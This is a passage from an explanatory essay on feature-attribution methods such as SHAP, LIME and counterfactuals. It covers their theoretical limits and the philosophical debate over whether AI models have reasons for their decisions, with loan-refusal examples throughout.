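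In the surcharge example, the output becomes guaranteed when the guarantor is added, in both orders, so the guarantor scores 1 and self-employment scores 0. For the function of four features, features 1 to 3 each score ⅓ and feature 4 scores 0. A corrected score is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. Corrected scores also work when outputs are categories, since they only require checking whether the output stays the same. For a model with continuous outputs, someone has to decide how small a change must be to count as the same output.

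But the corrected scores do not distinguish the lender's three original rules. If the lender requires both conditions or averages them, whichever condition comes second guarantees the decision. If either condition is enough, the first one guarantees it. Each condition therefore still scores ½ under all three rules. The sufficient rules distinguish "both" from "either", but summarising them as scores loses that distinction.

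Corrected scores also omit the direction of a feature's effect. They are never negative and always add up to 1, so a poor repayment record that leads to a rejection can get the same score as a good one that leads to an approval. An applicant might reasonably prefer the original SHAP scores for that reason, at least for a model that mostly adds up its features.

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings with those of nuSHAP, their tool for estimating the corrected scores, on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. They measured the overlap between the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1, with most of the weight on the top three. The average overlap was 0.84 on the iris dataset, which has only four features, between 0.05 and 0.70 on the other tabular datasets, and 0.00 on the digits. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which is too strong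 for some of the smaller datasets. Low overlap also doesn't show that SHAP estimated its own scores badly, because the two tools estimate different scores.

nuSHAP took an average of 49 seconds per digit, compared with 281 for SHAP. It achieves this on complex models by checking guarantees only against a sample of inputs. A set of features can therefore pass because the sample happens to contain no input that breaks the guarantee.

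### How long and how many

Finding a true guarantee means ruling out every possible exception. Fast methods exist for some models, including decision trees. When the problem is computationally hard, researchers use automated reasoning programs that search for an exception or prove that none exists. *Shapley Revisited* notes that even deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard for some very simple classes of classifier, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Computing a score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features would also show which features are relevant, so it is at least as hard. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the original scores, exact Shapley values, are also NP-hard to compute in general.

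A sufficient rule can also be too long to be useful. The bank with the points formula in the first section refused someone with an income of $28,000, debts of $14,000 and seven years in the job. No two of these facts guarantee the refusal, because changing the third can reverse it. An income of $42,000, debts of $2,800 or 17 years in the job would each have been enough for the applicant to pass. The only sufficient rule therefore lists all three values, and a reader learns little more from it than that the bank refuses anyone identical to this applicant. The contrastive sets are more useful, since they show that changing any one of the three features could reverse the decision. The attribution scores are better still for someone who knows the averages, because that person can use them to work out the weights and hence the whole formula.

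A decision can also have too many sufficient rules to read. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least ten of twenty conditions, and an applicant meets all twenty. Any ten of the conditions guarantee approval, so there are 184,756 sufficient rules. A Shapley value of 1/20 for each condition is easier to read, but the scores would be the same if the lender required all twenty conditions or only one.

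### Scores for combinations of features

Another remedy is to score combinations of features as well as single ones. With two conditions and "neither" as the reference, the interaction score for the pair is

f(both) − f(income only) − f(record only) + f(neither)

| Rule | Income alone | Record alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | −1 |
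| Average | ½ | ½ | 0 |

A positive interaction means the conditions reinforce each other, and a negative one means either can partly substitute for the other. Together with the reference person's output, the three numbers reproduce every output of the rule. Explaining the spider in Mittelstadt and colleagues' example requires an interaction score, because its legs and wings have to change together.

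With more features, scores for pairs may not be enough. In the function that requires feature 4 and exactly two of the other three, at least three features must be on for the output to be 1. If the reference has all features off, the scores for individual features and pairs are all zero, and only groups of three or four features can have nonzero scores. Twenty features have 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups. A full set of interaction scores would be as long as a table of the model's outputs for every combination of features, so in practice someone has to decide which groups to leave out.

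Even the choice of what counts as one feature affects the scores. In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang study conflicts between a group's attribution and the sum of its members' attributions, and analyse them through "and" and "or" interactions. Suppose a lender requires income, savings and a clean record, and the reference person has none of them. Each condition gets ⅓, so income and savings get a total of ⅔. If the lender's software records income and savings as a single feature, "sufficient means", that feature gets only ½, even though the lender's decisions are the same.

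### A test on additive models

Interactions cause most of these difficulties, so attribution methods should do well on models with few interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested this in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* They used models that add up separate terms, so the correct contribution of each term is known. Some terms used one feature and others combined several. The researchers generated 2,000 synthetic formulas and also trained additive models on real data.

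Carmichael and Scheirer compared LIME and SHAP with three other methods. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that uses the conditional rule, MAPLE fits a local linear model, and PDP averages the model's output over the data while holding one feature fixed. When a term combined several features, they added up the method's scores for those features and compared the total with the term's true contribution. They also converted the scores to a common definition of "contribution", for example by multiplying LIME's coefficients by the feature values.

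The table shows some of the errors on real data. An error of 0 means the scores were in the correct proportions, and an error of 1 means they had no similarity to the true contributions.

| Data and model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, sum of curves | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| House prices, neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
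| Credit, sum of curves | 0.003 | – | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| Credit, neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

SHAP was nearly perfect on the tabular data and the best method overall. On the synthetic formulas, every method got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a nuanced "no". They expect worse results on ordinary neural networks, which usually have more interactions. They also found that a method's scores could add up to accurate predictions without identifying the right contributions.

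That "no" applies more to LIME than to the theory behind SHAP. Exact Shapley values with the independent rule should pass this test without error. Linearity means each term can be scored separately, features outside a term score zero for it, and completeness makes the remaining scores add up to the term's contribution. SHAP's errors therefore probably come from estimating the values with limited samples. SHAPR's larger errors may come partly from the conditional rule, which can give credit to features that a term does not use.

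The test also allows many ways of scoring features that interact, because it checks only the total score for features that share a term. If the lender requires both a steady income and a clean record, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 pass, and so do 0.9 and 0.1.

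## Whether the scores tell what the model would do with other inputs

People use attribution scores to infer what a model would do if an input were different. They reason like a loan officer who knows why the bank refused an applicant and can usually say what it would have done if the applicant had earned more. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites researchers who scored the eligibility rules of clinical trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. The paper shows that a score does not generally support such conclusions, even if it is calculated perfectly.

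### The same score with opposite slopes

Suppose a lender's model uses only income, the applicant earns $40,000, and the reference person earns $20,000. Completeness then leaves no choice about income's score, which has to be the applicant's output minus the reference person's. Here are three possible models, each made of straight lines between the incomes shown:

| Model | $20,000 | $35,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 | Score for income |
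|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 0 |

Income scores 20 in both A and B, but a small raise would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. A and C give the same result at any income between $35,000 and $45,000, yet income scores 20 in A and 0 in C. Income can therefore make a difference even when its score is zero.

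The theorem extends this to any number of features, under three assumptions. First, the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. Second, the feature varies continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the reference lies outside the range in question (here, within $5,000 of the applicant's income). Third, the class of possible models is rich enough to include, for any response to the feature within that range, models that respond that way and continue piecewise linearly outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the third assumption, but linear models do not.

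Under these assumptions, for any response within the range and any score, some model has both. The proof keeps the model unchanged near the applicant and changes it further away until the reference output produces the chosen score, as in model C. Linearity lets the proof cover models with other features, because income must get the same score in a model that ignores them as it would if it were the only input.

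Now suppose someone sees a score of 20 and has to say whether a raise would help. If they answer "yes" with probability p, they are right about model A with probability p and right about model B with probability 1 − p. In general,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the lowest chance of a correct answer over all models of one kind (those in which a raise helps, say), and sensitivity is the lowest chance over all models of the other kind. Someone who ignores the score and tosses a coin does equally well by this measure.

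The measure is strict because it considers the worst case, and a lender's model may look nothing like B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also prove a result about averages. They consider the slope at x = 1 of models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. With a suitable reference, the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these models. The plain gradient always has the right sign because it is the slope. It can reliably detect whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes, but it is not guaranteed to detect a response to a $5,000 raise.

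### How the scores did on trained networks

Training might produce only well-behaved models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, took 20 test examples, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They tested whether the scores could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

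SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing for almost all combinations of dataset and question. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with a reference that set all features to their lowest values than with one that set them to zero, which was the average on the tabular data, but neither worked well.

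In the test of direction, a score above some threshold counted as a sign that raising the feature would help, which may have been unfair to SHAP. On the points formula from the first section, income scored −88 because the applicant earned less than average, even though each extra $1,000 would have added four points. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, recommend dividing a SHAP score by the feature's difference from its mean to get closer to a slope. Doing this might have given better results than those published, at least on the simpler tabular models. But the theorem applies to every way of interpreting a score. Dividing by the $20,000 difference gives one point per $1,000 for both A and B, which is still wrong for B.

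Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, use a weaker test. They call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of outputs on other inputs that the original output had left open. SHAP fails even this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. For any scores an applicant receives, and any outputs chosen for a finite sample of other applicants, some tree matches both. This remains true when scores are available for several applicants.

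The result also holds for sums of one-feature trees, even though SHAP did well on additive models in the last section. If a term can change by any amount between nearby inputs, knowing its value at an income of $40,000 doesn't help predict its value at $41,000.

SHAP becomes informative once tree depth is limited, but this guarantee can mean very little. A lender could rewrite 300 trees of depth 6 as one tree of depth at most 1,800. Finding a difference by the proof's method would then require comparing outputs on more than 2^1800 inputs. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

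### Asking the model instead

Someone with a specific question about how a model responds to changes can run the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this works with a guarantee if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change.

Suppose the question is whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%, and suppose that the output never moves by more than 1% for each 1% change in the feature. A movement of that size cannot appear all at once. It has to build up over at least a fifth of the 5% range, so a value picked at random from the range has at least a one-in-five chance of revealing it. The chance that n random values all miss it is at most

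(1 − 1/5)ⁿ

which drops below 10% after eleven tries. The test also never raises a false alarm, because the output of a model that ignores the feature will not move at all.

The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, according to the paper, which is little compute for many models. The impossibility theorem still applies to models with a limit on steepness, so for these models, querying works while SHAP and Integrated Gradients offer no guarantee. Gradient-boosted trees are harder because their outputs jump, and any number of random tries could miss a narrow step.

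### People who do not exist

SHAP runs the model on many changed inputs, but it chooses them regardless of what the user wants to know. With the independent rule, which mixes the applicant's features with other people's, some of these inputs describe people who could not exist. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that methods that shuffle features mislead when the features are correlated and the model is flexible, because they depend on how the model behaves on inputs far from its training data.

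Income and postcode show how much can depend on such people. Suppose half of a lender's customers earn $20,000 and live in a poor postcode, and the other half earn $100,000 and live in a rich one, where the cheapest rent is over $20,000 a year. The model outputs 1 for the second group and 0 for the first. Three models that fit these customers perfectly give a high earner from the rich postcode the following scores:

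| Model approves people with | High income, poor postcode | Low income, rich postcode | Independent rule: income, postcode | Conditional rule: income, postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high income | 1 | 0 | ½, 0 | ¼, ¼ |
| A rich postcode | 0 | 1 | 0, ½ | ¼, ¼ |
| Both | 0 | 0 | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |

The three models agree about every actual customer. Under the independent rule, the split between income and postcode depends only on outputs for two kinds of people whom the lender has never seen. Günther and colleagues prove a general version of this for two features that always coincide. In that case, a reader can learn nothing from SHAP scores about the model's outputs for real people beyond what the original output and the average already show.

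Those unseen people can still matter. If a low earner gets a much better job and doesn't move, they become a high earner in a poor postcode. The first model would approve them and the other two would not. An applicant's "what if" can therefore lead to inputs for which the lender has no data and has never tested its model's answers against real cases.

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members, warned about the independence assumption in *Explainability in machine learning*, pointing out that features such as loan amount and monthly repayment naturally go together. They generated data with 50 features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted four types of model, ranked the features using SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and repeated the whole process 500 times. The rankings matched the true weights almost perfectly when the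 features were independent. When they were correlated, the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in many runs one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking. The correlations were mostly weak, with a median size of about 0.20.

Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the weights that generated the data. A model trained on correlated features may have learned different weights, so the experiment does not show that the methods misdescribed the models. For example, the postcode model in the table predicts perfectly even if income determines repayment, and a score of 0 for income would then describe the model correctly but not the cause of repayment. Either way, the low agreement is a serious problem for a lender that wants to know what causes defaults.

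### Rankings that change when the lender retrains

The income model and the postcode model also illustrate a theorem from 2026. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their average importance over many inputs, and define three properties that one might want from a ranking:

- It is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher score in that model.
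- It is *stable* if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is *complete* if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up to a total.)

When features are strongly correlated, training can usually produce equally good models that differ in which feature they rely on more. Suppose one model relies more on income and another relies more on postcode. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both models. That order will be wrong for one of them, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

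The theorem is about retrained models. For one fixed model, SHAP can produce a ranking that is faithful and, if no scores are equal, complete. The theorem also differs from the one by Bilodeau and colleagues. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe that one as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, even though SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Correlated features often swap ranks only if they are also about equally useful to the model. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between retrained models, close to the maximum of 50%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, swapped in only 2%. Some of the instability came from changing the test data along with the model. When Caraker and colleagues used the same test data for every model, the number of unstable pairs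 fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

Of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one pair of correlated features that swapped places in importance more than 10% of the time. For lending, the evidence is mixed. In a simulation with five correlated types of income, 43.2% of refused applicants would have received a different main reason from another of the 25 retrained models. On real data from the lending company Lending Club, none of the correlated pairs was unstable, because the features in each pair differed so much in importance.

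Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over about 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order is unclear. This better describes what this kind of model tends to learn from the data. But the applicant's refusal came from only one model, which the average may not describe. If that model uses postcode but not income, telling the applicant that the two are jointly responsible would wrongly imply that a raise could change the decision.

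### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute over the independent and conditional rules comes from the same conflict. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither rule is right in general. They call the independent rule's scores "true to the model" and the conditional rule's scores, which share credit among correlated features, "true to the data". In the table above, the conditional scores are the same for all three models, so a reader cannot tell from them which one the lender runs.

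Their example of the first kind is a bank. They trained a model to predict defaults on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set up to ten of them to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the independent rule's ranking. This was bound to happen because the model was linear on the scale they measured, where a feature's independent score is exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature is set to its average. The result still confirms that the independent rule is the one to use for questions about changing a single input to a linear model.

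For the second kind, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They used a type of model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by the conditional rule recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by the independent rule. This would help a biologist choose which genes to test next, since a gene the model ignored might be the one that affects the response. The conditional rule spreads credit among correlated features, which can also help reveal proxies. In another of their models, which predicted deaths, body mass index was not an input but received credit because it was correlated with features that the model used. A regulator might similarly look for signs that a lender's model tracks ethnicity through postcodes.

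An explanation that is true to the data can still be wrong about the world. Ragodos and colleagues found 150 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME, and 42% of them drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model. In simulations, the scores often did not match even the direction of the true effects. The conditional rule is also hard to apply because it requires estimating how all the features vary together, which Cickovic and Serafino consider largely impractical for routine use.

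An applicant who asks "what if I earned more?" needs an answer that is true to the model. The independent rule comes closer to giving one, but its scores average over many combinations of other people's features, while the applicant is asking only about their own features with a higher income.

### Stating the what-if directly

A counterfactual explanation answers one such question. In the earlier example, where risk = debt² × term, shortening the loan from five years to two and a half lowered the risk to the lender's limit of 10. Running the model once confirms this, however complicated the model is and whether or not its features are correlated. The check doesn't require choosing a reference person.

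The counterfactual doesn't guarantee that a two-year loan would pass too, though the applicant will probably assume so and, with this formula, would be right. Günther and colleagues show a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) whose decision reverts when the input moves slightly away from the counterfactual. They prove that for complex models, no finite number of counterfactuals gives any information about the decision on any other input. Their standard for information requires certainty, so the proof doesn't rule out a reasonable guess based on twenty counterfactuals that all suggest the same answer.

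A counterfactual is more informative if it is provably the closest input with a different outcome. Every closer input must then lead to a refusal, so the applicant knows that no smaller change would have been enough. In practice, software searches for a nearby input without proving that it is the nearest. Which input is nearest also depends on the units. Reducing the debt to $14,100 would have been enough too, but whether that is a smaller change than halving the term depends on how many dollars of debt are treated as equal to one year. The applicant may be unable to reach the nearest input, a problem that *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) notes in work on counterfactual advice. If the lender retrains its model before the applicant reapplies, neither change may be enough anymore.

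The lender could make a broader promise, such as "with your present debt, any term up to two and a half years would pass". This is a sufficient rule that covers a range instead of a single value. For this formula, it follows from the algebra because risk rises steadily with the term. For a gradient-boosted model, someone would have to check every step in the output between zero and two and a half years. With all the other features fixed, the number of steps is finite, so a computer can check them all.

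## Whether the scores give the model's reasons

An applicant can know exactly which loan terms a lender's model would accept and still not know why the lender disfavors a longer loan. People usually answer a "why" question like this by giving a reason. Philosophers of action distinguish a person's reason for doing something from the many other causes of the action.

### Causes, motivating reasons and justifying reasons

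Suppose a loan officer called Ruth refuses an applicant late on a Friday. The payslips in his file stop in March, and she concludes that he has lost his job. In fact his employer changed its name, and a colleague filed the later payslips under the new one. Ruth is tired. If she had reviewed the file on a Monday morning, she would have phoned the employer and approved the loan. She also doesn't know that the applicant has just guaranteed his brother's large debts.

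The gap in the payslips and Ruth's tiredness are both *causes* of the refusal, since she would have approved the loan if either had been absent. Her *motivating reason* is that the applicant has lost his job. This is false, but she thought it counted against the loan, whereas she never thought her tiredness did. The brother's debts are a *justifying reason*, also called a normative reason, which is a fact that really counts against the loan whether or not anyone knows it. The refusal might therefore be correct even though Ruth's reason for it was mistaken.

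Someone could calculate attribution scores for Ruth by varying the details in her files and the day she reads them. Both "payslips stop in March" and "Friday" would correctly get negative scores. But the list of scores would not show which of the two she took to count against the applicant. It would also leave out "has lost his job", because that is a conclusion she drew, not an item in the file.

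### Beliefs and aims as a working assumption

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), argues that people can often judge a machine's decision by treating the machine as if it had beliefs and aims. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls it the *intentional stance*. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli claims only that something in machines can play a role similar to beliefs in our predictions, not that machines literally have beliefs.

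His example is a neural network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending from 80 inputs. He treats the inputs as the network's beliefs about the prisoner, and assigning a risk score as its aim. He also credits it with general beliefs picked up in training, such as "an offence above level 8 by someone over 21 means high risk". Anyone who knew the aim and all the beliefs could predict many of the network's ratings. If one of the general beliefs linked Hispanic heritage to crime, that alone would be grounds for contesting a rating.

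On this view, an explanation need not describe the system's internal process. It is often good enough for judging a decision if it is brief and lets people predict the system's outputs much better than chance. Zerilli thinks heatmaps and sensitivity analysis can help reveal a network's general beliefs, and calls one result from LIME "a very pure case of intentional explanation". LIME showed that a network was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. Zerilli describes this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf. Since snow is not a property of wolves, people can reject the network's reason as a bad one.

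LIME only highlighted parts of pictures, and a person recognised them as snow and supplied the general belief. The demand for prediction is a bigger obstacle, because Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted how outputs respond to changes little better than guessing would. Zerilli accepts that local methods will probably fall short when many features matter equally, and that people need a deeper explanation when the brief one doesn't predict well. Many lists of scores would then fail his test. He also grants that a brief, predictive explanation could work just as well without mentioning beliefs, so his argument doesn't depend on the model having a reason in the sense that Ruth had one.

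Zerilli argues, in part, that machines that take over human jobs should meet the same standard of explanation as the people who held them. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* replies that this overlooks how giving a reason puts pressure on people to act consistently with it. If Ruth tells her manager that she refused the applicant because he had lost his job, she has some pressure to treat the next unemployed applicant the same way. A credit model will also treat identical applicants identically, but nothing makes it conform to a sentence that someone has written about it.

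### What a person who answers for the decision needs

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start with the person who has to make the final decision. In their example, a hiring manager called Herbert ranks an applicant called April among his top three. He has good but not conclusive reasons, since she has relevant experience and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a foreign language and has worked abroad. The software leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs.

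Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell which of these is true, so either choice would be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues argue that he is therefore not fully responsible for his decision, because he cannot know whether he is discriminating against April or sparing the company a bad appointment. He could follow the software's track record, but it may be no better than his own, and it is hard to establish who the best candidate was. If the software only helped when it agreed with him, there would be little point in having both.

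They conclude that Herbert needs the software's motivating reasons. Justifying reasons would not be enough, because the software can be wrong about the facts. To explain how a program can have motivating reasons, they propose a "functional picture", in which a motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining the output, whether or not the program is aware of it.

Herbert also needs to know what role each piece of information played. Suppose that April got into Yale because her mother bribed the school. The bribe might be a *disabler*, which stops the Yale degree from counting in her favour, or it might itself count against her. Baum and colleagues point out that a counterfactual explanation, such as "without the bribe, the system would have recommended her", doesn't distinguish the two. Attribution scores can fail in the same way, as these two simple rules show:

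| Yale degree | Bribe | Rating if the bribe cancels the degree | Rating if the bribe counts against her |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 | ½ |
| No | Yes | 0 | −½ |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

With "neither" as the reference, April's Shapley values are ½ for the degree and −½ for the bribe under both rules. Herbert could not tell from these values whether the software treats the bribe as a mark against her character or only as a reason to ignore her degree.

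Baum and colleagues say in a footnote that LIME's outputs "are not reason explanations themselves" but are good starting points for finding them. In the main text, they treat LIME as a template for a simpler system, not yet built, that would make roughly the same recommendations as the original for similar inputs and to which one could properly attribute reasons. They acknowledge that the original system may have no reasoning process, or one that people cannot access or understand. If it has none, they would interpret its behaviour from outside. Otherwise, they would approximate the process.

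### Graff's argument

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects both proposals. The argument has the following steps:

1. Accounts of motivating reasons fall into two main families. Causal or dispositional accounts look for the reason in the states that lead an agent to act. Interpretative accounts look for the description that makes sense of the act from the agent's point of view.
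2. On the first type of account, those states have to ground a normative attitude, such as taking something to count against a loan. It is unclear how the states of a black-box model could do this.
3. On the second type, a reason explanation has to show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately about why the decision seemed right, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs.
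4. Black-box models, and the methods for explaining them, do not meet these conditions.
5. Explanation methods therefore do not provide reason explanations.

Graff recommends treating the results of feature-attribution methods as something other than reasons, such as causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much and rely on the systems too heavily.

The first premise seems fair to both opponents. Zerilli's use of the intentional stance fits most naturally with the interpretative accounts, and the functional picture fits most naturally with the dispositional ones.

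A credit model supports the second premise. The bank's points formula from the first section subtracts five points for every $1,000 of debt, and the bank refuses low scorers. A charity could use the same formula to offer free debt advice to the lowest scorers first. The formula would have all the same states and dispositions, yet debt would now count in favour of an offer. Debt counts against a loan because of how the bank uses the score, so the attitude belongs to the people at the bank. One could reply that the system includes the pass mark and the bank's purpose, but then the reason is the bank's as much as the model's.

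Language models make the premise less secure. A capable model can count a person's debts against them when asked to choose people for loans, and in their favour when asked to choose people for debt advice. To do so, it has to represent the purpose of the choice in some form. Researchers could look for that representation, as they looked for "Texas" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and check whether changing it reverses the effect of debt. If it does, that would show that the model has a state that plays part of the role of Ruth's attitude. Graff could answer that this state is only a more complicated disposition, and it is hard to say what experiment would settle that.

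The third premise is about follow-up questions. If asked why the applicant's job loss matters, Ruth can say that he would fall behind on the payments, and that the bank would lose money and he might lose his home. If asked why a credit model uses debt, its developers can say that people with more debt defaulted more often in the training data. If then asked why the model predicts defaults, they can only say that this is its task. Zerilli concedes that the aims of such systems are "somewhat trivial". The fourth premise therefore looks right for credit models.

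A language model can answer such questions at any length, and its answers will mention concerns that everyone recognises. But Graff requires accurate answers, and the model's account of its decision is another output, which may have little to do with what produced the decision. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applies a standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom giving a reason means taking on commitments. Speakers can lose the right to a claim if it conflicts with something else they say, and they are bound afterwards by how they repair or withdraw it. A language model might withdraw a bad reason when one user objects and then give the same reason to the next user.

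In his doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), Graff goes further and argues that no AI system, now or in the foreseeable future, has moral reasons, because such systems do not share our "form of life", a phrase from Wittgenstein. This claim is harder to test because it is unclear what a system would have to do to share our form of life.

These doubts about language models do little to support attribution methods. SHAP returns the same kind of list for a model with concerns as for a model without any, and users cannot ask it follow-up questions about either. Even if Graff is wrong about some models, he seems right that the scores alone do not show those models' reasons.

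### The case for machine reasons

In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend the opposite view, that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons, meaning reasons for action. Their first premise is that people use AI systems because the systems perform so well. In the abstract of a talk for the Utrecht University workshop *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), Schmidt adds that such explanations can faithfully describe what drives the outputs and need not be convenient fictions.

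The 2022 paper suggests a possible argument that a system giving good recommendations across a broad range of situations is not just lucky, so it must be responding to the facts that favour those recommendations. This is persuasive for some systems, but a system can also succeed on past cases without responding to such facts. Zerilli mentions a possible finding that pneumonia patients with asthma recover better than others, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. A model that relied on this could predict recoveries very well, but asthma would be no reason to send a patient home. Similarly, Ruth could refuse the right people for years by relying on missing payslips, if most applicants with missing payslips really had lost their jobs.

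Graff and Schmidt could agree about what causes the outputs, since Graff allows causal explanations. They disagree about whether such causes are reasons, and a list of scores would look the same whichever of them is right.

### Reasons vectors

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, avoid part of this dispute by using *epistemic* reasons, which are reasons for believing something, and by assigning them to neurons. They choose a set of sample cases and record a neuron's activity on each. This list of numbers is the neuron's *reasons vector*. To find out how strongly it supports a proposition A, they multiply the probability of each case by e raised to the neuron's activity, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and compute

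strength = ½ × log (odds of A afterwards / odds of A before)

For example, suppose two of four equally likely past loans ended in default. If a neuron's activity is 2 and 1 on the defaulted loans and 0 on the others, the four weights become 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1. The odds of default rise from 1 to 5.05, so the neuron supports "this loan will default" with a strength of 0.81. A negative strength would count against default. One neuron can support several propositions. Adding the vectors of several neurons gives the vector of the group.

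Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, using 1,024 test images as cases. For images of each digit, they found the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit. They replaced each neuron's activity with its average minus three times its current value. The network stopped recognising the digit every time, except for the digit 1. In a harder test, they used images of other digits and changed the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for a chosen digit. The network then named the chosen digit about 60% of the time, with lower success for 3, 4 and 9.

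These changes are evidence that the neurons affect the network's answers. The strengths alone would not be, because they depend only on how a neuron's activity relates to the correct labels. Even a neuron with no connection to the output would have a reasons vector. A thermometer would have one too, because its reading is a good reason for someone to believe that it is hot, although the thermometer does not believe anything. Reasons vectors give more information about a network's insides than input scores do, but they don't show that the network has the attitude Graff finds missing.

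### Justifying a decision without the model's reasons

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that LIME and SHAP are presented as giving motivating reasons but do not give them. In their loan example, an applicant named Steve is refused. They call LIME's coefficients for Steve a rationalisation because another applicant, Stacey, would get different ones.

That argument is weaker than their conclusion. If Ruth counted debt heavily against applicants on low incomes and ignored it for everyone else, she would have different reasons for different applicants without rationalising anything. A better argument for the conclusion is that the coefficients belong to a substitute model. Babic and colleagues also say that the motivating reasons of complex models are inaccessible to us, whereas Graff doubts that these models have any.

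Babic and colleagues would instead ask only whether a decision is justifiable. An appeals court in the United States reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without trying to discover what really moved the judge. Similarly, if a program puts a patient low on the waiting list for a kidney, people should ask how much the patient needs it, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and whether the whole queue is fair. Answering these questions requires moral reasoning, which Babic and colleagues do not think software should do. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* agrees that knowing how an algorithm reached a decision does not help to justify it, except by coincidence.

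This works well for a single outcome but less well for later ones. The brother's debts would justify Ruth's refusal, and an appeals court that saw only a sound written opinion would uphold it. But Ruth would still refuse the next applicant whose employer had changed its name. Herbert has a similar problem, since there may be respectable grounds for leaving April out even if the software did so because of her race. Babic and colleagues themselves note that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeals court. The decision-maker's actual reasons can therefore matter even when a good justification is available.

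### Scores as evidence about reasons

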